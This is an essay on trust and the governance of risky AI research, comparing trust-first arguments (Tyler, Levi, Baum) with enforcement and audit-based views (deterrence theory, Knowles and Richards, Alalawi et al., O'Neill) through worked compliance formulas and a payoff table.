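# Trust in Institutions and the Governance of Risky AI Research

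## What trust has to do with rules on dangerous AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of building new AI systems and finding better ways to build them. Some of it could do harm on a very large scale, and governments and academics have proposed rules to screen, slow or stop it. Such rules leave a lot up to the people they govern, because researchers work largely out of sight and often understand the work better than the officials who supervise them. This raises the question of whether researchers, companies, the public and rival states must trust the rule-makers before the rules can do any good, or whether inspection and punishment can be enough without that trust.

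### The research and the rules

Risky AI research is research or training that could cause large-scale harm, either directly or through its results. The clearest example is training a much more capable model. Training is a long computation that adjusts a program to fit a very large body of data, and nobody knows for certain beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of ways to check compliance, notes that the field still lacks a strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what goes into it.

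Another case is the automation of AI research, where AI systems take over improving AI. The worry is how fast progress could become. If machines did their share of the work instantly, cutting the human share to half would double the pace, and cutting it to one per cent would make it a hundred times as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, use this kind of reasoning to warn that the slow early stage could give people a false sense of security.

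Publishing a dangerous method is risky in a different way, because the publication harms nobody by itself but can't be undone. For example, a paper might explain how to train powerful models on many small, scattered computers, which would undermine any scheme that relies on monitoring large data centres.

Proposals to control dangerous AI research predate the systems that now worry people. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals made when the concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. Yampolskiy and a co-author had proposed review boards like those that oversee medical and social research at universities. The boards could supervise research, limit its funding or ban it completely. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board that could forbid any project posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson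 made the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave grounds for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate the research or prohibit it for a time. A separate mechanism would oversee scientific publications.

Most later ideas already appear there in outline. Under pre-publication review, researchers submit their results to an authority before anyone else sees them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) extends this to classification, under which researchers would release findings only once the government had declassified them. The precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default. A licence is permission to train or release a model, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a scheme in which the amount of computing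 involved determines whether one is required. Government access before release is milder, since officials can test a model early but may not have the power to refuse it. A pause stops some or all work for a period, or until developers meet a condition. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an international body would class restricted research as either controlled, which states would monitor, or prohibited.

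Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but thought it unlikely to come soon, because academics did not then generally regard AGI as a serious threat. In 2026 the US government has access to AI models before release, under an unpublished framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes as a de facto licensing system. Review boards that could forbid AI research, compulsory pre-publication review and a pause by treaty are still mostly proposals, and the working precedents for them come from medicine, nuclear weapons and arms control.

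### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is a willingness to depend on a person or institution that one cannot fully monitor or control. A laboratory trusts a government inspector when it hands over its training code and cannot see what happens to the code afterwards. Trustworthiness is being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone believes it. The inspector may guard the code perfectly even if the laboratory is convinced that the code will leak to a competitor.

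The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. It adds that, past a certain threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less the first trusts the second. Inspection can therefore replace trust in the laboratory, but it then requires trust in the inspector. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) divides trust in people into beliefs about ability, integrity and benevolence. Someone can hold some of these beliefs without the others. For example, a researcher may think officials are honest and well-meaning but unable to read the code.

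Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people ought to obey it. Outsiders could trust a private company's safety team to judge a model competently and honestly, yet still deny that the company has any right to decide for everyone else. The political scientist Margaret Levi makes this distinction for governments. Levi (2019) separates the trustworthy provision of services from the legitimacy of the people in power, and in *Trustworthy Government* she adds that good performance is not enough for legitimacy, because people also want an acceptable reason why these leaders hold power. Procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision and treats the people under it, can matter to both trust and legitimacy. A researcher may accept an unfavorable ruling if the board heard the case and gave its reasons.

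People also obey rules in two ways that look the same from outside. Voluntary compliance is obeying a rule because one accepts it or the body behind it. Enforced compliance is obeying because disobedience is likely to be detected and punished. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) applies this distinction to taxpayers. One taxpayer declares all income out of a sense of obligation and another because an audit looks likely, but both pay the tax they owe. A researcher who submits a paper for review may likewise act from conviction or from fear. The difference shows when the risk of detection falls, because the fearful researcher then has a strong reason to try evasion, which is avoiding a rule's purpose by concealment, misdescription or moving the work elsewhere.

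### Who has to trust whom

At least four relations of trust bear on these rules, and they need not rise and fall together.

The public depends on its government to know which research is dangerous and to act on that knowledge for the common good. But a state that draws on expert advice knows more than its citizens do, and can use that advantage to mislead them (Besley and Dray 2022, *Trust as state capacity*). Citizens also cannot opt out of the risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear a share of the risk from it.

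Researchers depend on regulators to tell dangerous work from harmless work and to keep what they learn confidential. Fear of abuse is reasonable, since Scher, who favours developing these tools, concedes that bad actors could use some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that developers who thought a regulation was a nuisance built on exaggerated fears could follow only its letter, and that the regulation might then fail. Convincing governments alone might therefore not be enough. This is an early form of the claim that trust must come first, though it was the two writers' judgement and they had no data on how developers behave.

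Governments need AI companies to give honest accounts of what their models can do, and companies need officials to keep secrets and apply the rules evenly. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the US government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did so under pressure and objected to making this process the long-term default. OpenAI complied even though there was little sign of trust on either side.

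A state that holds back on dangerous AI research has to rely on its rivals to hold back too. Scher assumes that states trust each other little and turns to verification, which means checking compliance with evidence that doesn't depend on the word of the party being checked. Sotala and Yampolskiy report one reason for suspicion, the economist James Miller's argument that a secret AGI programme would be so easy to run that most nations might break a treaty against one.

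Evidence about one of these relations may be of little use in understanding another. Studies of taxpayers are most relevant to researchers and their regulators, and barely relevant to rival nuclear powers. Even for researchers the comparison is imperfect, because a tax office deals with millions of people and understands their affairs better than they do.

### Why research is harder to police than products

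Research is harder to inspect than a product because it can stay inside the organisation that does it. A product has to reach customers, so an inspector can buy one or demand a copy. Much research consists of knowledge and computation, and the computation can be small. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these innovations took less computing capacity than that of eight H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres. An ordinary household doesn't own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of that size in the world. A nuclear weapons programme, by comparison, needs substantial infrastructure.

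Research is easier for inspectors to detect when it uses a lot of computing power, and anyone who wants to push the frontier must eventually use a lot, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Few people have the right skills. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands, so it is feasible to know who they are. Automation could weaken this second advantage, because an AI system that can do the research is easy to copy and harder to spot than a human expert, and there may be no colleague who could report the project. However, close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

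Few outsiders can judge AI research. Bostrom and colleagues describe a decision-maker who cannot follow a technical argument and so has to treat AI as a black box, about which qualified experts give obscure and sometimes contradictory opinions. Experts also have difficulty judging the research. Scher grants that its later effects are inherently hard to predict, and in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Ben Goertzel and a co-author point out that attempts to draw a clear line between AGI and narrower AI have failed. An official may have no way to tell an honest researcher from an evasive one, since both can describe the same experiment in the same harmless words.

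Research can also move to other countries. James Hughes, another writer in the survey, argued that outlawing a technology only sends it abroad. Algorithmic secrets are often small enough for a person to remember, and a trained model is a set of files, so both can be easy to move. Very large data centres, however, are about as hard to relocate as a factory, which is why so many proposals start with them.

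### Two versions of the claim

The claim that rules on risky AI research depend on trust has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, rules fail without trust. The weak version is that trust only makes rules cheaper to enforce and longer lasting, so a government can do without it by paying for enough inspection and punishment. One clear case of people following a rule despite distrusting its makers would refute the strong version. The weak version is harder to settle because it requires comparing how much rules cost to enforce and how long they last.

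Besley and Dray's model of citizens and governments helps to show where one version turns into the other. Complying with a policy costs some citizens more than others, with the costs spread evenly between zero and an upper limit E. Each citizen weighs that personal cost against the good the policy seems likely to do and the penalty φ to expect for disobeying. A policy that the facts justify brings a gain Δ per person, and one that they do not justify brings a loss δ. If citizens put the probability that the policy is justified at π, the share of them who comply is

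share = [πΔ − (1 − π)δ + φ] / E

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. Trust in the government acts through π, because citizens cannot see for themselves whether the policy is justified.

Suppose E = 10, Δ = δ = 8 and φ = 2. If citizens are 75 per cent sure that the policy is justified, 60 per cent of them comply. If a loss of trust lowers their confidence to 50 per cent, compliance drops to 20 per cent, and the government can restore it only by tripling the expected penalty, φ, to 6. This is the weak version, in which trust is never strictly necessary because a large enough penalty makes up for any amount of doubt. But the expected penalty depends on the chance of getting caught, and small experiments are hard to detect. If the government cannot raise φ above 3, compliance cannot rise above 30 per cent until more people believe the policy is justified, and the strong version is true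 in practice.

Kirchler and colleagues propose the same pattern without algebra. In their framework, differences in trust matter most where authorities have little power to detect and punish, and make no difference where that power is at its maximum, a point they think no real authority reaches. They assume this pattern rather than measure it. If it holds for AI research, trust should matter a good deal for small experiments and rather less for giant training runs.

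Both accounts measure success by the share of people who comply, which may be the wrong measure for AI research. A state can still pay its bills if a tenth of its taxpayers cheat. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that if a line of research is dangerous enough, a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. A rule could therefore fail even if nearly everyone trusted it, which is a reason to want verification even among people who trust each other.

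The strong version also says that trust has to come first. This is hardest to achieve in a transition, when new rules or new holders of authority replace old ones and have no record yet. In *Trustworthy Government*, Levi describes a loop in which a government that serves people well gets more willing compliance, which helps it serve them better. Such a loop could start just as easily with a rule that works as with trust, provided there is time for it to repeat several times. There may not be time if the first decisions bring lock-in, meaning that they become very hard or impossible to reverse.

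## The case that trust must come first

People who put trust first accept that punishment works. Tom Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale Law School whose research underlies much of this position, agrees that people break rules less often when they expect to be punished, but he argues that the effect is small and expensive to produce. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about five per cent of the variation in drug use. The likelihood of punishment matters more than its speed, and severity matters least. This is a problem for governments, because they can easily announce a harsher penalty but need inspectors to raise the chance of detection. A risk may also have little or no influence on behaviour below a certain threshold, which the criminologist Raymond Paternoster put at around 30 per cent.

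These findings come mostly from studies of ordinary crime. But if AI researchers respond to penalties as other people do, almost no penalty would have much effect when a regulator would discover only one hidden experiment in twenty. Researchers would need another reason to obey, and Tyler suggests a sense of duty towards whoever made the rule.

### From fair procedure to voluntary obedience

Tyler argues that fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, that this makes them feel they ought to obey it, and that people who feel this way follow its rules willingly and help it in other ways.

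Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe what people look for in a fair procedure. People want a chance to put their case before the decision, and they want the official to apply the same rules to everyone and be open about the reasons. They want courtesy and respect for their rights. They also try to judge whether the official means well, which is the hardest part to show because they can only infer it. A board that licensed large training runs could let a laboratory argue its case, hold a start-up and a giant company to the same threshold, and acknowledge the burden a delay would impose. Fairness matters when an authority writes a policy as well as when it applies one, so researchers might still consider a rule unfair if they had no part in making it, even if inspectors treated them politely.

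Results count for little in this account. According to *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), which looks back at Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, people cared more about whether the procedure was fair than about whether the outcome was favourable or even fair. In line with this, the share of Americans with high confidence in the police barely changed between 1993 (52 per cent) and 2014 (53 per cent), although violent crime fell by 48 per cent over roughly the same period. An AI regulator might get even less credit for success, because people don't see the disasters it prevents.

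The next link is a sense of duty to obey, which is different from agreeing with the rule. Most people have a moral reason to obey the law against murder, but many see nothing wrong with downloading music illegally. Tyler and colleagues argue that legitimacy can secure obedience without moral agreement, because people who accept an authority will defer even to rules they consider wrongheaded. Restrictions on AI research could easily need that legitimacy. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no moral objection to the forbidden experiment, and would give it up only out of fear or out of respect for the body that forbade it.

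Obedience of this kind should continue when nobody is watching. A system that relies on threats has to keep up its surveillance indefinitely. Tyler gives the example of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then rose again as drivers gradually realised they were still unlikely to be caught.

Legitimacy also brings cooperation. People who accept the police as legitimate are more likely to report crimes and appear as witnesses, and surveys find that legitimacy's advantage over rewards and penalties is greater for cooperation than for compliance. Cooperation may be the most important part of the argument when applied to AI research, because a regulator who understands the work less well than the researchers do needs insiders to disclose secret projects and to volunteer alarming results that inspectors would not know to ask about.

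Much of the evidence for the chain comes from surveys. In a random sample of Chicago residents, the perceived likelihood of punishment affected whether people obeyed everyday laws, but legitimacy affected it more, and a later national survey had the same result. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) used interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that those who thought their government trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. However, this was stated willingness, and nobody checked whether the same people paid their taxes. Law-abiding people may also think better of officials, which would produce the same correlation even if trust had no effect on behaviour. Panel studies and experiments have since tried to separate these explanations.

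Levi and her co-authors also give more weight to results than Tyler does in his work on the police. In their model, legitimacy comes from fair procedure and from the government's trustworthiness, which depends on leaders' motives, administrative competence and performance. Their version probably suits AI research better, because a researcher will know within minutes whether an inspector understands the experiment, while a driver at a checkpoint can't easily tell whether a police officer is competent.

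### Why trust would have to come before the rule

The points so far are compatible with trust growing slowly alongside a working rule, but Tyler wants it earlier because threats can destroy it. Leaders tend to overestimate what force will achieve, so they begin with sanctions, which alienate the community. When the results disappoint, leaders have already lost the goodwill they would need for a more cooperative approach, and the obvious next step is a harsher sanction.

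Tyler and colleagues argue that an authority that relies only on rewards and penalties is most likely to collapse in difficult times, because that is when it most needs cooperation and has the least to offer or threaten. Levi and colleagues similarly argue that a new government's success depends partly on how far it can establish legitimacy. They also cite a case in which belief had to come first, Britain's first income tax, which was introduced only after citizens had become convinced that the money would reach the treasury.

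Yet some of their own evidence suggests that trust need not always come before enforcement. They argue that people comply partly because they believe the authorities will catch those who don't, and that this belief matters more than the fear of being caught themselves. In Australia in the 1970s, workers whose employers withheld tax from their wages protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. An AI company might likewise accept a limit on training only if it believed that its competitors could not get around it. The regulator would then have to show that it could enforce the limit before it had earned much trust. Tyler, too, cites a recent study in which police trained in fair treatment were sent in large numbers to high-crime areas, and crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose.

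### Power and trust as separate routes

Kirchler and colleagues, who distinguished enforced from voluntary tax compliance, combine enforcement and trust in what they call the "slippery slope" framework. It can be pictured as a three-dimensional graph, with the tax authority's power on one horizontal axis, trust in the authority on the other, and the level of compliance as the height. Where power and trust are both low, people evade tax whenever it pays. As either one increases, compliance rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

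Power here means what taxpayers believe about the authority's ability to detect and punish evasion. An AI regulator with broad legal powers would have little power in this sense if everyone knew its staff could not interpret a training log.

In the framework, either power or trust can produce high compliance at a given moment, so the argument for putting trust first rests on how the two affect each other over time. Kirchler and his co-authors think that compliance is stable only when power or trust is at its maximum, which is unattainable, and that it tends to decline everywhere else. Once trust has fallen, a taxpayer takes a routine audit as an accusation and feels entitled to hold something back. The tax office responds with a closer audit, which the taxpayer takes as proof of unfairness. The researchers call this climate "cops and robbers", as opposed to "service and client", where the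 office helps people get their returns right. The decline is hard to reverse because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

An AI laboratory and its regulator could go the same way. The laboratory might see a request for records as a search for anything incriminating and hand over only the legal minimum. The inspectors would notice what was missing and ask for everything, and from then on every conversation would go through lawyers.

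Kirchler and colleagues also worry that enforcement may limit illegal evasion but does little about legal avoidance, which they consider by far the greater problem for tax offices. A threshold based on computing power invites the same kind of avoidance. A company that designs its training run to finish just below the threshold has broken no rule, however dangerous the model, and only a company that accepts the purpose of the rule would consider whether it should go ahead.

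Power and trust can also strengthen each other. When honest taxpayers trust the tax office, they report cheats, which makes the office more powerful. When the office catches real cheats, honest taxpayers trust it more. A comparison of Chile and Argentina suggested that credible sanctions could raise both trust and compliance. Kirchler and colleagues therefore recommend using both power and trust, starting with education and advice for people who are willing to comply and reserving prosecution for those who persistently refuse. *The slippery slope framework on tax compliance* (Prinz, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2014) later turned the framework into a formal model with one group of taxpayers inclined to comply and another inclined to evade. That division is important for AI research, where a small group bent on evasion could do most of the harm. *Cooperative tax compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler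 and Muehlbacher, 2014) describes how tax authorities in several European countries are applying the general idea by introducing cooperative programmes with taxpayers.

### How researchers might react to outside rules

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made a related argument about AI researchers themselves. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides the ways of influencing them into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives that outsiders impose, such as a government ban or a funding condition, and are meant to work even on researchers who would rather do something else. Intrinsic measures encourage researchers to want to build AI that is safe and good for society.

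Baum's main point is that an extrinsic measure also has an intrinsic side, because researchers react to it and their reaction can determine whether it succeeds. In his example of a good reaction, most people obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. His example of a bad reaction is a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning as a protest against government repression of free speech.

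Neither example is very close to AI research. Neighbours can see a dog owner who walks away, and their disapproval may be much of the reason people comply, whereas an experiment on a company's own computers has few witnesses. Flag burning is a protest only if people see it, but a researcher who resented a rule would have every reason to hide the violation. The flag-burning backlash is also a prediction about a law that does not exist. Baum is open about arguing by analogy. He borrowed cases from better-studied areas such as environmental protection because there was little research on how to promote beneficial AI. He has no data on how AI researchers respond to rules.

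Other writers on AI safety have nevertheless repeated the warning. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Baum as saying that regulation could backfire by making researchers look for ways around it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which also draws on Baum, warns that badly designed rules could alienate developers, who would then find ways to be less observable. The survey states the position briefly, saying that "effective regulation is preceded by cooperation".

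Baum suggests mostly social remedies, such as building norms within the research community, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, presenting safety in an appealing way and stigmatizing harmful work. The 2018 review also describes a more calculated technique from the same paper, which is to get researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety and remind them when they fall short, so that the discomfort of inconsistency changes their minds. These measures might make researchers care about safety without making them trust a regulator, since someone worried about dangerous AI could still think a government office is the wrong body to control it.

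Criminologists have a more developed account of why sanctions backfire. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, proposes that punishment increases later offending when offenders see it as unfair and as an attack on them personally, have weak ties to the authority or its community, and refuse to acknowledge their shame. He applies this to organisations as well as individuals. John Braithwaite (2018) argues that this defiance can outweigh the deterrent effect of the threat. Sherman also mentions the view that white-collar crime is easier to deter than street crime. This suggests that sanctions could deter AI researchers, since well-paid people with reputations to protect have a lot to lose.

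Fair procedure may not calm everyone, either. Drawing on several tax surveys, Valerie Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, distinguishes resistant from dismissive defiance. Resistant people object to how an authority uses its power, and would settle for a fairer use of it. Dismissive people deny that it has any right to command them. A researcher who thinks a licensing threshold is in the wrong place is resistant, and a hearing might well satisfy them. Even a courteous hearing would make no difference to one who thinks that no state may restrict science. People can move from resistance to dismissal, so resistant researchers may become dismissive if a regulator ignores their complaints.

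### The argument in numbers

A small formula helps to show how much work trust would have to do. It is an invented illustration and none of these writers uses it. Suppose that a researcher obeys a ban if

pF + D ≥ b

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty, D is the felt duty to obey and b is the gain from doing the forbidden work. Unlike the doubts in Besley and Dray's model, which concern whether a policy is justified, D depends on the authority behind the rule. It can be high even when the researcher thinks that the rule is a mistake.

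Let b = 10 and F = 50. A researcher with no sense of duty (D = 0) obeys if the chance of detection is 0.25, because the expected penalty is then 12.5. That chance might be realistic for a huge training run, but for a small experiment it could be closer to 0.05. The expected penalty would then be only 2.5, and D would have to reach 7.5 for the researcher to obey. The government could instead raise the penalty from 50 to 200, but Tyler's evidence on severity gives reason to doubt that this would work as well in practice as in the formula. If Paternoster's 30 per cent threshold applied to researchers, even a 0.25 chance of detection would have little effect, and compliance would depend almost entirely on duty.

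Duty can also be negative. If resentment makes D = −3, then p = 0.25 is no longer enough, since 12.5 − 3 is only 9.5. The researcher then breaks a rule that someone indifferent to the regulator would have obeyed. Raising p slightly, to 0.26, restores obedience in this case, but for the small experiment at p = 0.05, the penalty would have to rise to 260.

Baum's backfiring measures correspond to cases in which p and D are linked. Suppose the regulator increases inspections and p rises from 0.25 to 0.35, which adds 5 to the expected penalty. If the inspections are so intrusive that D falls by 6, the extra enforcement reduces compliance.

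The position's main prediction is that researchers will obey a regulator they consider fair more often than one they consider unfair, even if both impose the same penalties. Suppose two regulators each have a 0.25 chance of detection and a penalty of 50, but researchers consider the first fair (D = 2) and the second unfair (D = −3). By the formula, the first can hold back anyone who would gain up to 14.5 from forbidden work, and the second only those who would gain up to 9.5. Researchers whose gain falls between those figures obey the first regulator and evade the second. Much of this evasion would be quiet, such as a misleading description of an experiment. Colleagues should also be less willing to report it, which would lower the chance of detection, p.

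Levi and colleagues cite apparent examples, including a development levy in Tanzania and a graduated tax in Uganda that people considered grossly unjust and evaded on a large scale. But people may also have been unable to afford these taxes, and nobody held the penalties equal. A proper test would compare people who face the same penalties and differ only in how fair they think the authority is. If they evaded equally often, the last step in Tyler's argument, from perceived fairness to compliance, would fail.

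### Trust in a bad regulator

An authority can win trust that it doesn't deserve. Tyler and colleagues describe a study of drunk-driving checkpoints at which officers followed a script that had them explain the stop, ask for opinions on police policy and thank drivers for wearing seat belts. The encounters lasted two to five minutes and still improved people's views of the police, though nothing in the script required the police to become more honest or competent. In another study, people watched videos of police encounters and judged whether the officer had broken the law. Their answers depended more on whether the officer treated the resident fairly than on whether the action was legal. An AI regulator could win trust the same way, by holding consultations, publishing its reasons and sending polite inspectors, while approving whatever the largest companies wanted.

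Dennis Fox, a critic of the psychology of law, sees the belief that fair procedure matters more than whether the outcome is just as a main part of "false consciousness" about law. By this he means a mistaken outlook that keeps people content with an unjust system. Scholars of legitimacy concede much of this. Levi and colleagues say that legitimacy implies only that the population acquiesces in the use of power, and that governments have often drawn on it for morally dubious ends. Tyler and colleagues add that a sense of obligation can displace people's own moral judgement so far that they follow orders to harm others. AI researchers might likewise continue a project that frightened them because a board they respected had approved it.

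This objection does not refute the central claim, since rules could still fail without trust even if some trust is misplaced. But it does make compliance a poor measure of success, because a large D in the formula makes researchers obey a useless or harmful rule as readily as a good one. Levi and colleagues would rather base trust on things leaders cannot easily fake, such as laws and outside bodies that limit their power, elections that can remove them and parliaments that control their budgets. The equivalents for an AI regulator might be independent audits and courts that can overturn its decisions. People who want trust to come first therefore have their own reason to want outside checks, at least on the regulator.

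## The case for enforcement and outside checks instead of trust

Two groups of writers doubt that trust has to come before rules. One group thinks enforcement comes first, and people start to trust a regulator once they have seen it work. The other worries as much about the rule-makers as about the people who might break the rules, and wants outsiders to check the rule-makers too.

### Enforcement first

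Deterrence theory holds that people obey a rule when they expect to lose more by breaking it than they would gain. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that the certainty of punishment restrains people better than its cruelty, and the economist Gary Becker gave the theory a mathematical form in 1968. Its simplest version drops D from the formula pF + D ≥ b, so researchers obey if the expected penalty, pF, is at least as large as their gain from forbidden work, b.

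Enforcement that doesn't depend on a sense of duty has practical advantages. Officials can't easily change what researchers think of them, but they can hire inspectors and ask for larger fines. Threats may also restrain people Valerie Braithwaite calls dismissive, since no fair hearing would satisfy them. AI companies may be easier to deter than the drivers and drug users in Tyler's examples. A company has assets to lose and lawyers to work out its risks, and it needs chips and electricity that a government can cut off.

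The penalty still has to be big enough to deter companies. The European Union's AI Act, as first proposed, allowed fines of up to six per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs a project on trust in technology governance, warned in Carnegie Council's *If "trust is a must," three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) that companies often treat even large fines as a cost of doing business. Suppose a company expects an unsafe shortcut to earn ten per cent of its turnover. A six per cent fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were one in four, the fine would have to be at least 40 per cent.

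Deterrence theory explains why people might obey a regulator they distrust, but not why they would come to trust it. Knowles and Richards (2021) offer an explanation in *The Sanction of Authority*. Ordinary citizens mostly don't choose AI systems but are subject to them, often without knowing it. No citizen could check whether each of these systems deserves trust, so people can only judge what Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution", the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them. They think the public distrusts AI because it sees too little of these rules and their enforcement, and that teaching people how the technology works would not help.

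Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people trust an institution when its symbols, norms and powers fit together. A safety certificate has to mean something definite, and officials need enough power to act, with checks on how they use it. Norms lose their legitimacy when people break them and are not visibly punished. An AI laboratory that saw a competitor exceed a training limit and keep its licence would probably stop regarding the limit as a rule, even if the regulator had consulted everyone beforehand.

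Knowles and Richards therefore advise enforcing rules in public. Authorities should announce when they have found and shut down a harmful system, because hiding such cases damages trust. Companies should give detailed documentation to outside auditors who can understand it and have the authority to act on it. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law, which would help later auditors be consistent. Knowles and Richards even think explaining the inner workings of AI to the public could reduce trust, because it suggests people have to do the checking themselves.

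This is a theoretical argument, and the survey evidence for it is indirect. Sutcliffe cites a British government review which found that trust in the rules governing technology was the best single predictor of whether people saw a role for digital technology in the response to COVID-19. It was a much better predictor than their worry about the pandemic or their belief that the technology would work. But the finding doesn't show where the trust came from. Her project's own research offers more direct evidence, since it found that people trust governance most when they can see regulators penalising organisations and publishing breaches.

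Publishing breaches is harder when the offence is dangerous research. A regulator that caught a laboratory developing a forbidden training method might have to keep the method secret. The public would then learn only that a company had paid a fine for an undisclosed offence, and might reasonably wonder whether the fine was deserved.

### A game between users, developers and regulators

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use evolutionary game theory to model the relationship between enforcement and trust. In this kind of model, people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. Each round of the game brings together a user, a developer and a regulator, each drawn from a separate population. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, which in the model is the same as using it. The developer builds the system safely or cuts corners,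 and the regulator enforces the rules or saves the expense.

The table below gives the payoffs when the user adopts the system, using values from the researchers' simulations of cheap enforcement. A sale is worth 4 to the developer and brings the regulator 4 in funding. Safe development and enforcement each cost 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. A safe system is worth 4 to the user. The user's loss of 4 from an unsafe system is assumed for this example, since the researchers try many values.

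| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | −4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, and the developer and regulator still bear the cost of any safety work or enforcement they have done.

Developers in this example do better by being safe if the regulator enforces the rules (3.5 against 2.5) and by being unsafe if it doesn't (4 against 3.5). But the regulator does better by being lax whatever the developer does. A larger fine would not help, because developers pay it only if the regulator imposes it. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, developers build unsafe systems, and users don't adopt them. If unsafe systems still benefited users somewhat, people would adopt them anyway, and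 nobody would have a reason to make them safer.

More generally, developers choose safety only if

uxz > c

where u is the penalty, x is the share of users who trust AI systems, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules and c is the extra cost of safe development. This is deterrence theory with one addition, the x, which is there because the regulator punishes a developer only if somebody uses the unsafe system. With a penalty of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, x times z has to be more than a third. If every user trusts AI, a little over a third of regulators have to enforce. If only half of users do, the figure rises to two thirds.

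Dangerous research does not fit this part of the model very well. A training run can be dangerous before the AI system has any users, and a government can punish the developer for the run itself. The condition would then be uz > c, and public trust in AI would not directly affect developers.

Alalawi and colleagues examine a remedy in which governments reward regulators who catch unsafe developers. But as enforcement succeeds, regulators have fewer unsafe developers to catch and so less reason to continue. In one set of simulations, the reward for catching an unsafe developer, minus the cost of punishing, was 1.5, and enforcement cost 0.5. Even if every user adopts AI, regulators then gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that level, regulators become lax, unsafe developers return, and the cycle repeats. In other runs, users never came to trust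 AI, so regulators had no reason to start enforcing. Such a cycle might be tolerable for faulty chatbots, but it would not protect against research in which one violation could be catastrophic.

Their other remedy depends on the users. Suppose everyone can see which regulators do their job, and users refuse AI systems overseen by those that don't. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which in the model comes only from adoption. Enforcement still pays even when all developers are safe, so the cycle stops. With funding of 4 and enforcement costs of 0.5, only one user in eight needs to behave this way. But if enforcement costs 5, more than the regulator's funding, it doesn't pay even if every user refuses systems with lax regulators. In the simulations, this remedy worked well at the lower cost but failed at the higher one, where it also kept people away from systems they would have found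 useful. Because testing the most advanced models is expensive, the researchers recommend public investment in regulators' ability to do it.

The second remedy supports the idea that trust should follow performance, since users trust only regulators who have already earned it. However, regulators have no money to begin unless some users are willing to adopt AI at the start. Funding regulators from taxes would solve this problem. A harder problem is that the model assumes people can tell good regulators from bad ones. The model also does not account for companies moving to a country with looser rules, a limitation Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge.

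### Checks on the people who make the rules

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who is centrally concerned with how people could tell good regulators from bad ones, objects to making trust the goal. She thinks trust is valuable only when the person who receives it deserves it. She mentions the clients of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, as people who trusted too much. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Distrust can also be misplaced, as when some parents wrongly believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was more dangerous than measles, and put their own and other people's children at risk.

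On this view, an AI regulator can't measure its success by its popularity. Polls record attitudes to a type of official, and people can hold those attitudes without any evidence about whether a particular official is honest or competent. That evidence is hard to get because dishonest people have to hide their dishonesty. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill sees audits as a partial solution. A good audit gives the people being audited a reason to behave well and gives everyone else evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Many fail at the second task because only specialists can follow the report or because the simplified public version is misleading.

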